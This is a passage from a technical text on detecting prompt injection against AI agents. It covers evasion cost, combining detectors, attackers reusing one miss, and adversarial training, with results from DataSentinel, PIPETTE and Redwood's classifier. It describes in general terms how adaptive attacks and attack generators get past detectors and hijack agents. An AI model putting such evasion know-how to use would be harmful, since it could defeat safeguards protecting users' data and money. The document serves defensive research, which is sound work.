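| Feature | What the attacker must do | Likely cost |
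|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rewrite the text | Very low |
| Format | Present the same text differently | Low |
| Source | Get the text into a source the detector trusts | High, unless outsiders can write there |
| The agent's permissions | Find an agent with other permissions | High, if the target is a particular user |
| Action requested | Ask for something else | The attack no longer achieves its original aim |

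The requested action is hard for an attacker to change because it is the purpose of the attack. An attacker who wants a user's files can word the request in many ways, but the agent must still send the files somewhere. A detector that checks the agent's proposed action can catch this regardless of the wording. It offers less protection against attackers with more modest aims, such as adding a phishing advertisement to an email the user asked for.

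Munirathinam observes that the defenses that hold up against adaptive attackers tend to rely on properties attackers cannot easily change, such as the origin of a text. Origin is hard to change only if outsiders cannot write to the source. In Liu's τ-bench test, for example, the agent received product names from the retailer's own database, but sellers could write those names.

Gimenez and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of features matters, because they tested the same kinds of classifier on both feature sets. None of the classifiers in this table is monotone.

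| Classifier | Standard features: AUROC | Samples that withstood every attack | Hard-to-change features: AUROC | Samples that withstood every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 81.0% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 0.98 | 75.0% | 0.92 | 99.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.89 | 0% | 0.84 | 93.5% |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, became much more robust with a small loss of accuracy. It had a much higher AUROC than the monotone trees using the same 40 features. Each automated attack was limited to 60 seconds, so a patient attacker would probably do better. Choosing the features required expert knowledge of what attackers can do, and Gimenez and colleagues say that another field would need its own experts.

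### Combining weak defenses

If any one of several detectors can block an input, evading all of them is at least as hard as evading the strongest. It is much harder only if each detector requires a different change to the input. If one change evades them all, the weaker detectors don't make evasion any harder.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three published detectors of manipulated images and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. They measured the attacker's effort by distortion, the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Fooling the unprotected image classifier took an average distortion of 0.11. Fooling it while also evading all three detectors took 0.18, which is 60% more but still too little for a person to notice.

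Images made to evade one of the detectors also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair, which helps explain why the combination added so little. Attacks on a different defense, which combined classifiers specializing in different groups of digits, needed 81% more distortion but still always succeeded. These figures do not apply to text, because an attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly but cannot do the same with words.

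Results for text defenses have been similar. According to Munirathinam, two teams adapted their attacks to published defenses in 2025 and got past them more than half the time.

Munirathinam also ran a small test of a combined system, using 20 attacks adapted to evade prompt-shield's writing-style detector. That detector caught none of them, but the full set of 34 detectors blocked all 20. With the learned classifier turned off, the other detectors still blocked 14.

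This shows that an attack can evade one detector and still be caught by another. The attacks targeted only one detector, so the test does not show whether the full set would withstand an attacker who adapted to all of it. The learned classifier flagged all 20 inputs on its own, so the test also gives no evidence that combining the detectors worked better than using the best one. Even for this kind of attack, detecting 20 out of 20 inputs is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 86%, at 95% confidence.

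### Repeating one mistake

Evasion cost is usually a cost per discovery, not per attack. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argues that average error is misleading when an attacker can find one mistake and repeat it. If a classifier makes errors at a rate of r, an attacker who tries inputs at random needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. The attacker can then send the same input every time. Over m inputs, the error rate becomes approximately:

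(m − 1/r) / m

With an ordinary error rate of 2% and 10,000 inputs, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find an error, and the classifier is then wrong on about 99.5% of the inputs. Limiting that share to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Similarly, an attacker would need about 100 attempts to get past a detector that catches 99% of attacks.

Spreading the weights makes an attacker work harder to find the classifier's first mistake, but the attacker can then reuse it. The extra work deters an attack on one person, but matters little for a template sent to a million inboxes. Goodfellow concludes that a fixed classifier cannot solve this problem and that models should keep changing after deployment. Retraining is one way to change them.

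A detector's security also depends on how easily an attacker can search for inputs that evade it. Goodfellow gives the example of a guarded building with face recognition, where every failed attempt risks arrest. But if the same system is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and test it in private. Anyone can download an open-source injection detector and test attacks against it with almost no risk or effort.

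Prompt-shield has a component that lowers the threshold for any source whose inputs repeatedly score close to it. This makes it harder to search for an input that gets through a live system. In Munirathinam's test, ten inputs from one source scored 0.65 and were allowed under a threshold of 0.70. The system then blocked an input from that source that scored 0.63, but allowed one with the same score from another source. An attacker could get around this by using several accounts or by searching on a private copy first.

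Features from outside the text can make it harder for an attacker to reuse an input that the detector missed. If the score depends on the user's request and the agent's permissions as well as the wording, a text that evades detection with one agent may be caught with another. An attacker with a private copy of the detector would also have to guess what each user asked for.

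## Training the classifier on adversarial examples

Developers can look for a detector's mistakes before attackers find them, then train the detector on those mistakes. In *adversarial training*, they train a model on attacks produced against its current version, usually in repeated rounds. This is meant to lower the loss on the worst inputs an attacker could produce, whereas ordinary training lowers the average loss on a fixed set of examples and so may do little against attacks that nobody has written yet.

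### The worst permitted variant

Let f_θ be a classifier with parameters θ, x an input and y its label, attack or benign. V(x) is the set of variants of x that the attacker is permitted to make, and the loss ℓ is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. The objective is:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [maximum over x′ in V(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)]

The attacker picks the variant of x in V(x) that maximizes the loss, and the developer trains the classifier to minimize the average of these maximum losses. For a benign input, V(x) usually contains only x itself, since few people alter their own harmless text to get it blocked. The average must still include benign inputs, because otherwise the classifier could minimize its loss by flagging everything.

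The formula assumes that every permitted variant has the same label as the original. Image researchers can usually ensure this by allowing only changes too small to notice. Text has no equivalent limit. Deleting "not" from "Do not send the customer records to this address" turns a warning into an attack, and an attacker can replace every word of an injection without changing what it tells the agent to do. The label can also depend on what the user asked for.

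One solution is to permit any text that still makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. The developer runs each variant against an agent in a test environment and keeps those that succeed. This labels the variants automatically, but an injection that fails against the test agent might work on another. Human reviewers can judge such cases, but they cost much more.

Under either definition there are too many variants to check them all, so training uses a search to approximate the maximum. *SecPO* (2026), a method for training models to resist injections, tries 240 candidates for each training example and keeps the one with the highest score. The search may still miss the worst variant, so a low loss can mean either that the classifier is robust or that the search is weak.

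### Redwood's project with human attackers

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this approach on a text classifier, with people as the attackers. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained the classifier to reject any sentence from a story-writing model that introduced an injury to a character. Injuries stood in for the catastrophic actions of a future AI system.

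The team began with 166,210 labelled story excerpts and ran three rounds of attacks. Contractors first wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased examples like these to produce another 12,514. Contractors also wrote 4,904 more using a software tool.

Training on all of these roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a miss, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The final classifier caught most of the examples that earlier versions had missed. The earlier versions also missed most of the examples that the final one missed, so the training seems to have removed weaknesses without adding many new ones. On ordinary excerpts, the first and last versions each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

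A doubling is a modest gain when an attacker can reuse one success. Ziegler told Filan in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that the gains were against the kinds of attack used in training. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found more blatant misses than the contractors had.

The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the model could write another sentence, but an agent cannot ask for another version of an email. The team tried and failed to train a language model to find harmful excerpts that the classifier missed. Later projects have automated the search, and those that attack an agent in a test environment can also check automatically whether an attack worked.

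### The training loop

For an agent's detector, adversarial training might go as follows:

1. Run the agent's own tools on ordinary tasks and record their outputs as benign examples.
2. Plant attacks in those outputs, wherever an outsider could write.
3. Add *hard negatives*, which are benign examples that look like attacks.
4. Train the detector.
5. Search for attacks it misses and benign outputs it wrongly flags.
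6. Check the label of each apparent mistake.
7. Group the misses by technique.
8. Retrain, and repeat the search.
9. Release the new version only if detection holds and false positives stay within budget.

The agent's own outputs matter because detectors tend to do badly on inputs whose form differs from their training data.

Rajesh Khanna Bolloju described a similar loop in a 2026 SecWest talk, *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*. The classifier checks prompts, rather than tool outputs, for harmful requests. Its developers also had almost no recorded attacks, so they generated harmful prompts for many combinations of goal and disguise, and used an automated judge to check the labels. The classifier predicts the goal and the disguise as well as whether the prompt is harmful.

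Attacking agents then send new prompts to the live model. Attacks that the model is confirmed to have missed go into the next round of training, along with legitimate prompts that it blocked. A new version replaces the old one only if it passes tests of both detection and false positives. SecWest gives no figures in its summary, so the talk illustrates the design but isn't evidence of how well it works.

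### Hard negatives

If all the planted attacks have unusual formatting and no benign example does, the classifier can learn to detect the formatting instead of the attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a remedy for detectors that read a model's activations: add matched examples for each formatted attack.

| Training example | Attack-like formatting | Attacker's request | Label |
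|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | Yes | Yes | Adversarial |
| Same request in plain text | No | Yes | Adversarial |
| Harmless look-alike | Yes | No | Benign |
| Clean twin | No | No | Benign |

The clean twin is the same tool output, at the same point in the task, without the injection. If the four kinds are equally common, half of the formatted examples are attacks and half are benign, so formatting alone does not predict the label.

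The source of the hard negatives also matters. Shire and Kim found that adding specially written ones nearly eliminated false alarms on other specially written prompts but removed fewer than half of those on prompts from public collections. Adding more did not help, and they did not test hard negatives taken from the public collections. Hashmi and colleagues cut false alarms on NotInject by training on other prompts from the same set. A developer should therefore take hard negatives mainly from the detector's own false alarms on real traffic.

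### Checking and grouping the misses

As a detector improves, a larger share of its apparent misses are labelling errors. Suppose a search rewrites 10,000 attacks and accidentally makes 5% of them harmless. A detector that misses 1% of the 9,500 real attacks lets 95 through. If it also correctly passes 475 of the 500 harmless texts, then 83% of its 570 apparent misses are not attacks. Training on those 475 texts as attacks would teach the detector to flag harmless text.

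Redwood's contractors were supposed to submit an excerpt only if they believed it described an injury, but reviewers found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten training examples and 21% of the paraphrases. With corrected labels, the rest could serve as benign examples that resemble injuries.

Grouping the misses by technique is necessary because automated attackers often reuse the same techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) classifies successful injections into 34 techniques. The attack tool PIMiner used one technique in 93% of its successes. Another tool, CtH, succeeded in 96.9% of the scenarios in one comparison, but its successes covered only 21 of the 34 techniques. AutoPI's own tool covered 31, although the taxonomy probably favors a tool built around it. With the misses grouped, a developer can train on a similar number from each group and hold some groups out of training for the release test.

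Retraining only on the latest misses could make the detector forget older attacks, as in the spam game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes a training mix for web agents that should reduce this problem. After the first round, the target is half new attacks, a quarter attacks from earlier rounds and a quarter clean tasks.

### The release test

The developer has to set the threshold again after each retraining. When Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times with different random starting points, the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Keeping the old threshold could make a new version look better or worse only because its scores had shifted.

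Confirming a low false-positive rate requires a large test. If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign outputs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 benign outputs with no false alarms.

The detection test should include attacks that change in response to failure. *BrowseSafe++* includes such a procedure for testing agents, which a developer could adapt for detectors. The procedure tries each injection as written and, if that fails, revises it using feedback from the attempt until it works or the budget runs out. The developer should test every version of the detector with the same budget, since a smaller one would make a new version look more robust than it is.

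### DataSentinel and the two-player game

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trained a detector by alternating between improving the attack and improving the detector. (This is not the Liu who compared fifteen detectors.) The detector gives a language model a secret random string and an instruction to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. If the model obeys an injection in that text instead, the string is missing from its answer, and the detector flags the text. This works best when the model is easy to hijack, so the team trained it to be more vulnerable to injections.

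Let g be the bait model, k the secret string, f the model the attacker wants to hijack and t the output the attacker wants from it. The loss ℓ(k, g(x)) is small when g repeats the string, and ℓ(t, f(x)) is small when f produces the attacker's output. In each round, a simulated attacker looks for a text x′ that maximizes:

−ℓ(k, g(x′)) − α ℓ(t, f(x′))

The part with g rewards evading the detector, and the part with f rewards an attack that still works. This avoids having to define permitted variants by their wording. The developer then adjusts g to minimize:

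average over attacks of −ℓ(k, g(x′)) + β × average over clean texts of ℓ(k, g(x))

This trains g to repeat the string when the text is clean and to fail to repeat it when the text contains an attack. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost about $0.90.

The game made a large difference against adaptive attackers who knew everything except the secret string. The table shows how often the strongest attack evaded three versions of the detector when the attacker wanted the model to judge a text's sentiment.

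| User's task | Untrained bait model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicate sentences | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Correcting grammar | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Detecting hate speech | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Comparing sentences | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Detecting spam | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarizing | 39% | 27% | 4% |
| Judging sentiment | 93% | 96% | 87% |

The last row differs because the user and the attacker wanted the same kind of task done. In that case, the attacker only needs to alter the data to make the model give the wrong answer, without adding an instruction. The invoice-paying agent has the same weakness, since a false account number on an invoice can redirect a payment without any instruction to the agent.

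Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier in the same kind of game. Its false-positive rate averaged 53% across the seven tasks (ranging from 30% to 72%), compared with 72% for a classifier trained without the game. Both classifiers learned from a single summarization dataset, but unfamiliar text doesn't fully explain the errors, because the game-trained classifier also flagged 59% of clean texts from the summarization task. Much of DataSentinel's success therefore seems to come from the bait rather than the game.

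The success did not carry over to agents. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that combined image detectors, tested DataSentinel on AgentDojo against fixed attacks. With a small Qwen model as the agent, DataSentinel reduced the average attack success rate only from 33.3% to 23.4%, while PIGuard reduced it to 3.3%. Liu and colleagues had trained and tested DataSentinel mainly on short texts, not tool outputs, which may explain part of the gap.

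### PIPETTE and the value of varied attacks

He et al. also tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes better training data. They ran two attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 simulated agent tasks. Each is a language model that learns by trial and error to write successful injections. Against the Qwen model, PISmith hijacked 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked 33.39% and collected 4,282.

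The team trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. Two of the attacks revised the injection repeatedly over about 250 attempts. The team repeated the experiment with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the model imitates its own behavior on clean inputs. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. It also includes results for a third generator that the team designed.

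| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trial and error | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, trial and error | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith supplied more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, but its attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups. Only the difference between 19 and 11 is large, and a gap that size would still occur roughly one time in ten if the two collections were equally good. Simple attacks had also already worked on all 40 tasks against the untrained Qwen model. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes the test as a small one on known weak spots. PIPETTE's results are more convincing because its attacks produced the strongest agent in all four setups.

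#### Many rewordings of a few techniques

He and colleagues think PISmith's extra attacks were mostly rewordings of a few techniques. Both older generators encourage variety, but they judge it by differences in the text, so a generator can repeat the same technique in different words. If this explanation is right, Zorz writes, the larger collection added more copies of the same attacks without covering more techniques.

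To measure coverage, the team had a language model describe how each attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An algorithm reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring techniques. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully these techniques explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training.

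PIPETTE's generator receives an extra reward for each attack:

extra reward = (1 if the attack works, otherwise 0) × (1 − share explained by known techniques)

A working attack that repeats a known technique earns almost no extra reward. PIPETTE's coverage score on Qwen reached about 0.60. Its collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks, so size is not harmful in itself and could even explain part of PIPETTE's advantage. The team says it has not shown that low coverage was the only cause of the weaker results, and it has not checked the scoring model against human judgments.

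#### Whether the lesson applies to detectors

PIPETTE trains the agent, not a separate detector, but the effect of repetition should be similar. If 6,000 of 7,000 training attacks use one technique, a detector can classify most of them correctly by learning a cue specific to that technique. Training then does little to teach it what the other 1,000 have in common.

The definition of a technique may need to change for detectors. He and colleagues treat wording as noise, which makes sense if an agent responds to the trick behind the words. But a detector may depend on the words themselves, as prompt-shield's synonym detector does. New wording is useful training data for such a detector, so the developer should group missed attacks by the features the detector uses as well as by the trick.

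PIPETTE's attacks had to succeed against an undefended agent, and many of them may be easy for a detector to catch. A direct test would be to train the same detector on two collections of equal size, one with many rewordings and the other with many techniques, and compare the results on techniques in neither collection.

Adversarial training can also make an agent worse at ordinary work, which resembles a rise in false positives. The Llama model completed 40% of clean tasks before training, but only about 16% after imitation learning on attacks from either older generator. PIPETTE's full training method avoids this loss. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. These checks resemble the two cues in the earlier example of joint classification. The Qwen model completed 57% of user tasks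 under one kind of attack with the checks, and 45% without them.

### Training several signals together

A system that combines several detectors has to learn how much weight to give each one. Three changes to training could make the combination more robust, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

#### Unseen attacks for the combiner

The model that combines the component detectors' scores, or *combiner*, should learn from attacks that those detectors have not seen. Stacking already holds out individual examples, but a held-out attack may use the same technique as many training attacks. A stricter approach is to hold out every attack that uses a given technique.

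Suppose detector A catches 99% of familiar attacks but only 40% of those with a new technique, while B catches 80% of both. Each flags 1% of benign inputs, and the two are conditionally independent. If B flags an input and A does not, a combiner fitted to familiar attacks calculates a likelihood ratio of:

(0.80 / 0.01) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.8

A's silence cancels B's alarm. For new techniques, the correct ratio is:

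(0.80 / 0.01) × (0.60 / 0.99) ≈ 48

At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the estimated risk is 0.08% when it should be 4.6%, so an agent with a 1% threshold lets the attack through. Fomin's classifiers did much worse on datasets held out of training, which suggests that such errors are realistic. However, Fomin did not compare ways of fitting a combiner.

#### Dropping signals at random

During training, the developer can hide each signal with probability q, so that the combiner cannot rely on any one of them. A hidden signal must count as missing, not as "no alarm", because the absence of an alarm is evidence that an input is harmless.

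This also steadies the weights of near-duplicate signals. If two detectors always return the same score s, hiding them at random makes their weighted total vary, with a variance of:

q(1 − q)s² × (w₁² + w₂²)

Weights of 3 and −2 otherwise fit as well as 0.5 and 0.5, but they make this variance 26 times as large, so training favors the equal weights. The developer should sometimes hide all the wording signals together, because a single rewrite of an attack can defeat them all. A veto works better for signals that should determine the result on their own, such as a call to a decoy tool.

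The closest evidence comes from spam filters trained on random subsets of features, which had mixed results. Those experiments did not involve prompt injections or a model that combines detector scores.

#### Penalizing shared errors

A developer can also train detectors to miss different attacks. Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be one minus the risk score that each of two detectors gives to attack x. Their joint loss could be:

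L₁ + L₂ + λ × average over attacks of m₁(x)m₂(x)

L₁ and L₂ are the detectors' ordinary losses. The added term is large only when both detectors give an attack a low score, so it focuses each detector's training on attacks that the other misses. It doesn't penalize shared false alarms, which do less harm than separate ones. A large λ could make each detector worse on its own, so the developer should choose λ by measuring how often both detectors miss attacks that use held-out techniques.

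Yong Liu and Xin Yao introduced a related method in 1999, *negative correlation learning*, which trains several models at once so that they learn different things from the same data. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*. Their method penalizes classifiers during training for being vulnerable to the same small change in an image. They report that attacks on one classifier fooled the others less often, and that the combined classifiers were more robust than earlier combinations.

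That is direct evidence that penalizing shared weaknesses helps image classifiers. Like the earlier results on combined image detectors, it is only weak evidence for text.
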